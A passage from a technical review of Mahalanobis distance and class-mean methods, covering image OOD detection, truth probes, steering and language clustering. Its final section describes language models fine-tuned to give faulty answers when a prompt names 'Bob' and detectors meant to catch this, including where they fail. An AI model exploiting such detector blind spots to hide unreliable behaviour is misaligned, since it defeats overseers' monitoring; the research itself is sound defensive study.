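| Average in the full comparison (21 networks) | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |

The main comparison covered 12 networks, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, and didn't include EVA02-L. Results with the original vectors ranged from 25.3% to 45.7%. In the full comparison, the adjusted scaling was only 0.4 percentage points better than unit length on average. Its main benefit is avoiding the worse results that unit length gives for networks such as ViT-L.

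That harm is one of the better-supported findings here. ViT-B and ViT-L appear to be the same networks that Müller and Hein tested, and scaling their vectors to unit length raised FPR@95 by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points in both studies. But for ViT-B with its original vectors, Müller and Hein report an FPR@95 of 25.7% and Janiak and colleagues report 35.7%, on the same five OOD datasets. The two groups may have prepared the images differently, so it is safer to compare methods within each study than figures between them.

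### Neural collapse

Training also changes how the classes are arranged. As a classifier continues to train after it has learned to label all its training images correctly, its last hidden layer tends towards the very regular pattern of neural collapse. The compact classes mentioned earlier are one of the four parts that Kim and Yoon describe:

1. The representations of each class shrink towards their class mean.
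2. The class means become equally far from their common centre and equally far from one another.
3. The output weights of each class point in the same direction as its class mean, measured from the centre.
4. The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean by Euclidean distance.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1). For ten classes, this corresponds to an angle of 96.4 degrees, close to the 96 degrees that Su and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

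The fourth part follows from the second and third. Write g for the common centre of the class means and expand the squared distance:

‖x − μ_c‖² = ‖x − g‖² − 2(x − g)ᵀ(μ_c − g) + ‖μ_c − g‖²

The first term is the same for every class. The last term is too, because all the class means are equally far from the centre. The nearest class therefore has the largest (x − g)ᵀ(μ_c − g). When collapse is complete, this quantity is the network's output score, apart from a positive factor and a constant that all classes share.

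In a completely collapsed network, the class mean nearest to an input by Euclidean distance always matches the network's own prediction, even for unusual inputs, so it can't serve as an independent check. The distance itself can still show whether the input is near any class.

Mahalanobis distance is undefined under complete collapse, because the variance within classes is zero and the covariance matrix has no inverse. Real networks do not collapse completely. In a nearly collapsed network, Mahalanobis distance depends on the small variances that remain, so it can still give a different result from Euclidean distance.

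### Using the distances to all the classes

The usual detector uses only the smallest distance. Kim and Yoon instead sorted each image's distances to all the class means, using unit-length vectors. For an ordinary image, one distance was small, and the rest rose sharply and then levelled off. OOD images tended to be far from every class, with a less distinct minimum.

To use this pattern, MahaVar subtracts a multiple of the variance of the distances from the smallest distance:

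score = smallest D²_c − α × variance of D²_c across classes

A higher score means the image is more likely to be OOD. Suppose there are ten classes and an ordinary image has a squared distance of 0 to one class and 100 to the other nine. The variance is 900. If an OOD image has a squared distance of 60 to one class and 100 to the other nine, the variance is 144. The variance is zero for an image equally far from all the classes.

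Kim and Yoon proved that ordinary images have a higher variance than OOD images when the class means are arranged as in neural collapse, each class is compact, and the vectors of OOD images point far enough away from every class mean. Their proof also gives a formula for the ideal case, where vectors measured from the centre have unit length and distances are Euclidean. In that case, the only property of the input that affects the variance is the share of its vector's squared length that lies in the directions separating the class means.

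This suggests a slightly different interpretation from theirs. In the ideal case, the variance measures how much of the representation concerns the known classes, but the smallest distance is needed to show whether one class stands out. For example, a vector pointing exactly halfway between two class means lies entirely in the directions of the class means, so its variance is as high as that of a perfect class member, even though two distances tie for the smallest. In their ImageNet tests, the variance alone had an AUROC of only 59.91%.

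Combining the two gave modest but consistent gains in average FPR@95:

| Known classes | Original vectors | Unit length | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.50% | 49.64% | 45.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.68% | 70.33% | 68.03% |
| ImageNet, average of three networks | 62.86% | 47.42% | 44.74% |

On ImageNet, AUROC rose from 87.75% with unit-length vectors to 88.64% with MahaVar. The largest improvement was on iNaturalist, where FPR@95 fell from 22.22% to 16.12%, but FPR@95 rose slightly on Textures.

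Unlike scaling vectors to unit length alone, MahaVar needs some OOD images to choose α. If α is too large, the variance dominates and detection gets worse. Kim and Yoon also tried a ratio-based version without α. On ResNet-50, it did about as well as the tuned version (FPR@95 of 39.96% and 41.27%, respectively), so the gain there doesn't seem to depend on tuning.

In theory, MahaVar should help less when a network has too few dimensions for its class means to be equally far from one another. A thousand class means need at least 999 dimensions. MahaVar raised AUROC by 1.19 percentage points on ResNet-50, which has 2,048 dimensions, and by 1.20 points on Swin-B, which has 1,024. On ViT-B, which has 768, it raised AUROC by only 0.30 points. This fits the theory, but ViT-B is the only one of the three networks with too few dimensions, and it differs from the other two in many more ways.

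### Does unit length give the best detector?

Müller and Hein found that Mahalanobis distance with unit-length vectors was the best detector for 30 of their 44 ImageNet networks and for seven of the eight networks they tested on CIFAR-100.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, reached a different result on small datasets. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, in three ways and fine-tuned a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They ranked 22 detectors and used statistical tests to find which were indistinguishable from the best.

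Mahalanobis distance worked better on vectors scaled to unit length than on the original vectors in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the vision transformer, but the unit-length version rarely reached the top group of detectors on either model. On ImageNet, it was the best detector in 34% of cases, more often than any other, compared with 6% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

In these studies, scaling representations to unit length usually improves Mahalanobis distance, but the results differ on whether this makes it the best choice on small datasets. This may be partly because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested more competing detectors. On their vision transformers, the leading detectors often reconstructed each representation from the main directions of the training data and measured the error. Müller and Hein didn't test most of these detectors.

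The best detectors also varied with the degree of neural collapse. In the VGG-13 networks, which were close to collapse, detectors based on class means or class boundaries did well as OOD images became less similar to the known classes. In the vision transformers, which were much less collapsed, detectors that measure reconstruction error did better.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used this pattern to choose detectors for new networks. A model trained on the VGG-13 results produced good shortlists of detectors for ResNet-18, another convolutional network, using only measurements of ResNet-18's collapse. For ImageNet networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, its shortlists were about as good as random ones of the same size. Cluster geometry affects which detector works, but nobody has found a rule that holds across all kinds of network.

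### Networks trained on a single narrow domain

Rescaling and better scores cannot recover information missing from the representation. A network can learn to tell diseases apart in X-rays without representing that its input is an X-ray, because every training image is one. It may therefore respond to a photograph of a handwritten digit much as it would to an X-ray.

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) divide the information in an image into features that distinguish the classes and features that identify the domain. They prove that if the two are independent, and if training finds the most compressed representation that still predicts the class, then that representation contains no information about the domain features. Keeping any would add to its size without improving the predictions.

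Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training compresses less than this. The argument also has a gap, because the theorem describes the representation only on the training data. A network can ignore the small differences among X-rays and still respond unusually to an image that isn't an X-ray.

A second theorem, in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), deals directly with distances. It applies to a network whose representations lie almost entirely in the few directions that separate its classes. If OOD images differ from ordinary ones by at most ε in those directions, and the average squared length outside them is at most τ² for both groups, then the two groups' Euclidean distances to their nearest training examples differ by at most ε + 4τ² on average.

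This bound doesn't always hold. Suppose all the images of each class have the same representation, and every OOD image lies 0.1 away from one of these points, in a direction outside the class directions. Then ε is 0 and τ² is 0.01, so the bound is 0.04, but the distances differ by 0.1. Detection can also work when the difference is small. In this example, every OOD image has a larger distance than every ordinary one, so AUROC is 100%.

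Yang and colleagues argue separately that, for Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage that adds a constant λ to every variance, the directions outside the class directions can add at most their squared deviation divided by λ. A squared deviation of 0.01 can add at most 0.01 when λ is 1, but up to 10 when λ is 0.001. Weak signals can therefore still affect the distance if λ is small. But no distance can separate inputs whose representations are identical, as with Islam and colleagues' images.

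Yang and colleagues measured how much is lost in practice on eight single-domain datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images, food and rocks. They withheld about a third of the classes from training and tested detection both on these classes and on images from other domains. Their FPR@95 is the share of ordinary images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images, which reverses the definition used so far.

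DINOv2, listed in the table, is a general-purpose vision model trained on varied images without labels. "Frozen" means Yang and colleagues used it without further training.

| Network | Score | Other domains | Withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Highest softmax probability | 51.31% | 73.01% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis | 25.55% | 70.12% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Mahalanobis | 22.30% | 68.30% |
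| Frozen DINOv2 | Mahalanobis | 1.09% | 81.21% |

The two DINOv2 rows are the most informative because they show the same network before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance separates images from other domains almost perfectly. Fine-tuning on a single domain makes the error about 20 times as high, although it somewhat improves the network's ability to recognise withheld classes.

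In six of the eight datasets, the ResNet-50's variation was concentrated in about as many of the 2,048 directions as there were classes. The other directions still had some variation, and OOD images deviated more than ordinary ones along them in 38 of 40 training runs. This may be why Mahalanobis distance, which magnifies small deviations in low-variance directions, did much better than the softmax probability on other domains.

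Yang and colleagues addressed the problem in training, where it arises. They trained the network to predict both the class and the part of DINOv2's representation that doesn't separate the classes. This encourages the network to keep more than the directions that separate the classes. The parts added for training are then removed, so running the network takes the same compute as before. With Mahalanobis distance on ResNet-50, the error fell from 25.55% to 13.94% on other domains and from 70.12% to 59.07% on withheld classes.

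Their 2025 paper uses two networks instead. Frozen DINOv2 first rejects any image that is too far from its nearest training images, and the fine-tuned network then checks the remaining images for unfamiliar classes. This takes more computation, but each network performs only the check that its representation still supports.

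## Language models: separating true from false statements and one language from another

The image classifiers above learned their categories in training. A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), without labels for which statements are true or which language a sentence is in. To get class means for "true" and "false", a researcher has to write example statements, run the model on them and average the representations for each class. The model produces a separate vector for every token at every layer, so the clusters depend on which texts, layer and token the researcher picks.

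### Choosing the texts, the layer and the token

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote simple statements that place a city in a country, translate a Spanish word or compare two numbers, along with negated versions of some.

To find where the models represent truth, Marks and Tegmark gave them the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked them to label it true or false. They then replaced one vector at a time with the matching vector from a prompt about Toronto and measured how far the answer moved towards "true". The vectors that affected the answer were over the city's name, at the end of the statement, and just before the answer. Marks and Tegmark analysed the vectors over the full stop at the end of the statement. When they tried the last word instead, the main directions sometimes reflected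 the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

The direction from false to true statements also depends on the texts used. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for "larger than" statements was opposite to that for "smaller than" statements. In the largest model, the two directions were aligned. For city statements and their negations, the directions in the 13-billion-parameter model were opposite in early layers, at right angles in later ones, and finally aligned.

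Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like how closely a city and a country are associated, which correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found an example of this in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. A linear classifier trained on plain city statements was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated statements was about 0%, so it almost always ranked false ones as truer than true ones. It worked on both kinds by the middle layers. True and false arithmetic statements became separable only in later layers.

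The mix of texts also determines how much of the variation in the representations reflects truth. Marks and Tegmark's statements differ in little except truth, and the top two principal components of their representations separate true from false. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used more varied statements with Llama-3.3-70B. True and false statements were intermixed along the highest-variance directions and separated only along lower-variance ones.

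### The difference of means and its covariance correction

The simplest truth probe takes the direction from the mean of the false statements, μ⁻, to the mean of the true ones, μ⁺. Write θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and let m be the midpoint. The probe's score is θᵀ(x − m), and a positive score means that x is nearer to the "true" mean by Euclidean distance. The corrected version is

θᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)

where Σ is the shared covariance. This is linear discriminant analysis, so a positive score now means that x is nearer to the "true" mean by Mahalanobis distance.

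The two versions disagree when some other feature varies along a direction that isn't at right angles to the truth direction. Suppose there are two activations, and truth adds 1 to the first while falsehood subtracts 1 from it. A second feature, such as how famous the city is, adds the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 2, to both. Each also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

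The difference of means is (2, 0), so the plain probe uses only the first activation, where the effect of fame often hides the effect of truth. The corrected direction is proportional to (4.25, −4). The second activation contains no information about truth, but it shows how much fame has added to the first, and the corrected probe subtracts most of that amount.

Suppose we want to make the model treat a false statement as true by adding a vector to the statement's representation. For each probe, we add a vector along the probe's direction, just long enough to raise the probe's score by the difference between the scores of the two class means.

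| Direction | Statements classified correctly | Change in first activation | Change in second activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 69% | 2.00 | 0 |
| Corrected by the inverse covariance | 92% | 1.06 | −1.00 |

The corrected direction is much better for telling true statements from false ones. But the plain difference exactly matches how the representation changes when a statement is true rather than false, while a step along the corrected direction makes only about half of that change and also alters an activation that doesn't depend on truth.

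### Predicting truth and changing the answer

Marks and Tegmark used the corrected probe on new statements of the kind it was built from, and the uncorrected probe on other kinds, where the covariance may differ. In the two larger models, the probes were about as accurate on these other kinds of statement as logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear classifier. Probes built from both kinds of number comparison labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

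The probes weren't simply detecting probable text. Among negated translations, the largest model tended to assign lower probability to true statements than to false ones (correlation −0.89). A probe built from likely and unlikely text that made no factual claims did worse than chance on statements where truth and probability were opposed.

For the causal test, Marks and Tegmark showed the model two labelled translations and a third without a label. They added the probe's direction to the vectors at the end of the third statement, or subtracted it, and measured how the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" changed. An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled a false statement true as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

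| Statements used to build the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
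| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The difference of means usually had the larger effect, by a wide margin in the smaller model and a narrow one in the larger. This fits the two-activation example, because for Gaussian classes with the same covariance, logistic regression finds the corrected direction. The comparison is indirect, though, because Marks and Tegmark didn't use the corrected direction itself to change the output.

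The last row weakens the claim that these directions represent truth, because a difference of means that classifies truth poorly still moved the smaller model's answer 70% of the way from false to true. Marks and Tegmark think this may be because true translations are also the probable ones (the correlation is 0.95). If so, the fact that a direction changes the answer doesn't prove that it represents truth.

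### A direct test of the two directions

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two directions and everything between them. They used

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

This is the corrected direction with shrinkage towards the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the plain difference of means, and a smaller one keeps more of the covariance correction. They expressed λ as a multiple of the average variance per activation. That average is about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model, so a raw λ of 1 would nearly remove the correction in Llama but barely change it along most of Gemma's main directions.

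The experiments used true and false answers to questions, and positive and negative reviews, in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Pushing a representation harder along a direction changes more than the target concept, so the comparison used strengths at which each direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

In the main tests, the best direction for detecting a concept was never the best for steering, which means adding a vector to change the model's output. Steering worked best with directions closer to the plain difference of means. The same pattern appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. With reviews, however, an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the plain difference, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

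The covariance correction is therefore useful for measuring which class a representation resembles, but an intervention should use little or none of it. The overlap between classes still matters for interventions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found, across 36 datasets of model behaviours, that steering with the difference of means worked better when the two classes overlapped less along the line between their means.

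### How far one pair of class means reaches

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested whether "true" is a single category. It used statements whose truth depended on definition, observation, logic, a work of fiction, or ethics. A linear probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others. But these probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 55%, on cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with the user and on statements made after an instruction to play a dishonest person.

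A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on all of them, so the model does have a general truth direction, but training on only one kind isn't enough to find it. The general direction was not useful for steering. In a smaller Llama model, steering with it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while most of the directions specific to one kind of statement slightly increased it.

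The paper also found an excellent predictor of whether a probe would transfer, which it calls Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For two probe directions u and v, this is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

with Σ the covariance of all the new texts and v a probe trained on them. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Despite the name, the formula contains Σ and not its inverse, because it compares directions and not points. It is also exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new texts, which makes the result less mysterious. If a probe gives nearly the same scores as one that works, it will work too.

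*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) proved that the relationship is nearly linear when the classes are balanced, well separated and Gaussian along the probe's direction. The share of variation explained fell from 98% to 79% when the reference probe was a plain difference of means.

None of these scores measure how close a text is to either class, so even a question or a line of nonsense gets a positive or negative score. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared two-class probes with probes for more than two classes in 16 language models, and the probes with more classes did substantially better. The two kinds of probe also used different training methods, so the extra classes may not explain all of the improvement.

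### One Gaussian per language

Separating languages involves many classes. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) tested four measures of how much a model shares representations across languages. They applied the measures to 21 models from five families, ranging from 125 million to 14 billion parameters, using 1,012 sentences translated into ten languages.

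One measure, adapted from work by Shani and Basirat, models each language as a Gaussian cluster. At each layer, it works as follows:

1. Take the vectors of 10,000 tokens per language.
2. Use principal component analysis to keep the fewest directions that contain 98% of the variance, with a minimum of two.
3. Compute each language's mean and its own full covariance matrix in those directions.
4. For each token, divide the probability of its own language by that of the most probable other language.
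5. Report the share of tokens for which this ratio is below 1.

When each language has the same number of tokens, step 4 applies the Gaussian rule with the log-determinant. A high proportion means that tokens often fit another language's cluster better than their own, which the method treats as sharing.

The table compares this share with "neighbour overlap", a measure based on how often a token's five nearest neighbours come from other languages. It also shows a transfer score, the average accuracy in other languages after training on English examples of five tasks.

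| Model | Tokens that fit another language better | Directions kept | Average cosine of random pairs | Neighbour overlap | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 21% | 20 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 79% | 2 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3% | 3,477 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 3% | 1,702 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 2 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 89% | 2 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

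OPT was trained mostly on English text, so its low share is expected. XGLM was trained on 30 languages and transfers much better, but its share is also 3%.

### How anisotropy misled the measure

Anisotropy means that a model's vectors are spread very unevenly over the possible directions. The vectors can share a large offset, so that any two of them point almost the same way and have a cosine near 1. A few directions can also contain nearly all the variance. OPT has only the shared offset, with an average cosine of 0.99 but thousands of directions needed to cover the variance. Qwen3-8B has both properties, and two of its 4,096 directions contain at least 98% of the variance.

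The second property made the Gaussian measure misleading. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the language from only the directions the measure kept and from only those it discarded. In layers where the Gaussian measure was high, classifiers using the kept directions did no better than guessing, while those using the discarded directions were 96% to 99% accurate, so the model still represented the language almost perfectly.

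Random guessing among ten languages would also produce the 90% figure for Qwen3-8B, because it would rank a token's own language first one time in ten and another language first the other nine. The figure is therefore not strong evidence of sharing.

Covariance scaling did not solve the problem, because each language's full covariance matrix covered only the plane that remained after step 2. Suppose two directions have a variance of 10,000 each and don't differ between two languages, while a third has a variance of 1 within each language and means 6 apart. Mahalanobis distance in all three directions would classify 99.9% of tokens correctly. But the first two directions contain 99.95% of the total variance, so the 98% rule drops the third, and accuracy falls to 50% whatever covariance matrix one uses afterwards.

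Holmström and colleagues didn't test Mahalanobis distance in the full space. Such a test would need a good covariance estimate, and small-sample error may already explain XGLM's 3%, because the measure scores the same tokens used to fit the Gaussians. With 10,000 tokens in 1,702 dimensions, a token's squared distance from its own language's mean averages about 1,702. Its expected squared distance from the mean of another language with exactly the same distribution would be about 2,052. Almost every token would therefore seem to fit its own language better, even with perfect sharing.

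Across the 21 models, the rank correlation with the transfer score was 0.90 for neighbour overlap and 0.52 for the Gaussian measure. It was 0.84 for a third measure, which correlates each activation across translated sentences, and only 0.14 for the fourth, CKA, which compares the overall pattern of similarities between sentences. Only neighbour overlap's link with transfer remained after checks for model size, model family and task. Neighbour overlap uses all the directions and no covariance matrix. Subtracting the common offset first changed its scores by only 0.003 on average, so the narrow cone of vectors had little effect on them.

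*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) switched the output language of seven models by pushing their representations along language directions found with principal component analysis. The layers where this worked varied with the model and the pair of languages, just as the layers that separate true from false statements vary with the task.

### Clusters found without labels

An alternative is to let an algorithm find the clusters and ask afterwards what they contain. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, did this for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with a mixture of factor analysers, a set of Gaussian clusters that each have their own mean and a simplified covariance:

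C_k = W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ

W_k has ten columns, which describe the main ways members of cluster k vary. Ψ is a diagonal matrix, shared by all clusters, that accounts for the remaining noise. This makes it practical to give each cluster its own covariance. In Llama, with 4,096 activations, a full covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, while W_k has 40,960.

They fitted mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 clusters at two layers of each model, using 100 million vectors from a large text collection. They set the initial means with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then trained all the parameters to make the observed vectors as probable as possible. They assign each new vector to its most probable cluster.

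Some clusters were narrow and centred on one token, such as "National" in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. Shafran and colleagues had a language model label a sample of the clusters from 25 typical contexts each, and checked its labels against those of graduate students. Gemma's clusters mostly followed the type of token, and more so as the number of clusters grew, whereas Llama's mostly followed meaning, even with 32,000 clusters. The same sentence could therefore be grouped with other uses of a word in Gemma but with other texts on its subject in Llama. Two models are too few to show what causes this difference, and they differ in size and in several design choices.

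Results obtained without labels still depend on the researcher's choice of layer, text collection and number of clusters. In both models, increasing the number of clusters produced more narrow ones. A category that people would name may also span several clusters. Among 670 clusters, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. One group of neighbours covered emotions, with separate clusters for happiness and surprise, and a single class mean for "emotion" would average over all of them.

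Cluster membership also does not capture everything the model represents. One test measures whether researchers can locate and alter specific information inside Gemma. The cluster means alone were enough to do this for a place's continent, country and language. But when the information was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, using only the means reduced the score from 80% to 39%. That information lay in how a vector deviated from its cluster's mean.

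The means also worked for steering. Moving a vector part of the way towards a cluster mean usually produced text that was more fluent and closer to the intended concept than adding a difference of means did. The comparison isn't quite even, because the cluster means were scored on their own clusters' themes, while the differences of means were scored on concepts taken from a different method. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either.

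## Language models trained to answer unreliably: comparison with a single reference cluster

Researchers need examples of both true and false statements to compute a class mean for each. Someone who wants to catch a model misbehaving may have examples only of good behaviour. They can still compute the mean and covariance matrix of those trusted examples and measure each new input's Mahalanobis distance from that mean. But with a single class mean, a large distance shows only that an input is unlike the trusted examples, not which other category it resembles.

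### Models with two ways of answering

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes language models for testing such detectors. Each training prompt contains a question with two possible answers and a person's name. The training answers are correct when the prompt names Alice and follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 78. He places a city in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is east, and he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words. Bob's answers are often right by luck. For example, many eastern cities are also northern.

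Their detector used linear probes trained to predict the model's answer at each layer. The detector joined the probes' outputs into one vector per question, fitted a Gaussian to the vectors for Alice's easy questions, and measured Mahalanobis distance from it. On hard questions, this distance separated Bob's prompts from Alice's with an average AUROC of 90% to 95%, depending on the type of probe.

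Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could work by checking only for that name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each way of answering. The trusted examples came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four Alice-like names. The test examples came from the hardest quarter and used twelve other names from each group. On Mistral 7B, this change made detection harder or no easier on every task except modular addition.

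The extra names don't remove the shortcut completely. To answer correctly, the model has to learn which group each name belongs to, so its representation may separate the groups whatever method it then uses to answer.

### What the detectors compared

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each task. Besides activations, they tried "attribution", an estimate of how much the yes-or-no answer would change if one replaced the output of part of the network with its average. A variant called "probe shift" applies the same idea to a probe that predicts the model's answer. They scored each feature by its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean or by the local outlier factor (LOF). These are the average AUROC figures for the main combinations:

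| Feature | Score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 81.6% | 74.1% |
| Activations | LOF | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 82.7% | 63.9% |
| Attribution | LOF | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 84.6% | 65.2% |
| Probe shift | LOF | 85.2% | 73.7% |
| Activations | Quantum entropy (uses the whole test batch) | 93.6% | 79.1% |

An earlier research update from EleutherAI, the research group that led this work, reports 87.1% for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations. That was the best result of any score that judges inputs one at a time. The 2025 paper reports a result 5.5 percentage points lower for the same detector, perhaps because it combines layers differently. This gap is larger than most of the differences between the Mistral detectors, so their ranking is weak evidence of which ones work better.

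Two other methods did clearly worse on Mistral. Rephrasing the question and checking whether the answer changed gave an AUROC of 50.6%, and a probe trained on correct statements and common misconceptions gave 64.2%.

### Results by task

The differences between tasks are very large, and the averages do not show them. In this table, "best" is the highest AUROC that any one-at-a-time detector reached on the task in the 2025 paper.

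| Task | Mistral, average of detectors | Mistral, best | Llama, Mahalanobis on activations | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subtraction | 91.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 88.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 87.8% | 99.9% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Squaring | 96.2% | 97.6% | 100% | 100% |
| City population | 90.9% | 98.7% | 49.1% | 58.1% |
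| Hemisphere | 80.4% | 95.2% | 51.7% | 58.3% |
| Implication between sentences | 73.6% | 95.7% | 53.2% | 55.8% |
| Review sentiment | 48.8% | 76.0% | 54.1% | 74.1% |
| Science questions | 52.4% | 64.2% | 36.5% | 57.2% |

Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all the models and tasks. The "best" columns don't weaken this conclusion, because one can only pick the best detector for a task after seeing which inputs were anomalous.

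Some of the failures are weak evidence against Mahalanobis distance. On the science questions, over 99% of the easy statements were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false, so even Alice's test prompts differed greatly from the trusted ones. Llama also never properly learned Bob's rule for the science, hemisphere and implication tasks, which left little for a detector to find. Excluding these three tasks raises Llama's average from 74.1% to 85.7% and leaves city population and review sentiment as the real failures.

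A shortage of trusted examples doesn't seem to explain the results on population and sentiment. The datasets were small compared with the 4,096 activations, which makes the covariance matrix unreliable. But LOF doesn't use a covariance matrix, and it reached only 58.1% on population and 48.8% on sentiment.

AUROC also doesn't measure how well a threshold set on easy questions would work on hard ones, because it compares Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions. A detector needs a threshold, and the only trusted examples for setting one are easy. In one of Mistral's middle layers, Alice's hard population questions lay in a visibly different place from the easy ones. A threshold fitted to the easy questions could therefore reject many correct answers to hard ones, even with an AUROC of 100%.

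### Why scoring a whole batch helped

EleutherAI's best detector on Mistral, quantum entropy, uses all the unlabelled test inputs together. It whitens them with the trusted covariance matrix, then gives extra weight to distances along the direction in which they vary most.

A shift of 4 standard deviations in one of 512 directions is hard to detect unless one knows which direction to measure, but a batch of inputs can reveal that direction. If half of 1,000 test inputs have this shift, the variance along it is 5, while chance alone produces variances of up to about 2.9 in other directions. If only 1% of the inputs have the shift, the variance is 1.16, which is too small to distinguish that direction from the others.

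The experiment therefore favoured batch scoring, because Bob has one rule per task and appears often in the test set, so many anomalies share a direction. EleutherAI points out that the advantage could disappear if each anomaly were of a new type. Collecting a batch also takes time, so batch scoring can't prevent harm caused by the first bad answer.

Access to the batch wasn't enough by itself. On Mistral, two other batch methods, which fitted additional Gaussians to the test inputs, reached 82.8% and 77.8%. On Llama, quantum entropy raised the average by 5.0 percentage points over plain Mahalanobis distance. Half of that gain came from sentiment, where AUROC rose from 54.1% to 78.9%. On city population, quantum entropy's AUROC was still only 53.8%.

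### Why detection failed on Llama

In a second update, EleutherAI describes Llama as less quirky than Mistral on the difficult tasks but "still unambiguously quirky". This is too strong for the three tasks whose rules Llama hadn't properly learned, but it holds for population and sentiment. On those two tasks, Llama was less confident in its answers, and its answers to Bob's prompts leaned more towards the truth.

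The update found that one quantity predicted the detector's success well:

separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance of the representations

The numerator is the squared Euclidean distance between the mean representations of Alice's and Bob's test prompts. Separation was lower for Llama than for Mistral. In the 2025 paper, no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

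These limits are close to what one would expect in a layer with 4,096 activations. If both clusters were round and equally large, and the trusted mean and covariance were known exactly, a separation of 0.01 would give an AUROC of about 62%, and a separation of 0.1 would give about 99.9%. The real clusters aren't round, but the calculation shows how a modest increase in separation can make detection nearly perfect when it had been only slightly better than chance.

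The separation doesn't explain why Llama represents the two kinds of prompt so similarly. It was only weakly related to how much the names changed the model's answers. Computing it also requires examples of Bob's behaviour, so a user can't use it to tell in advance that the detector will fail.

### More elaborate descriptions of the activations

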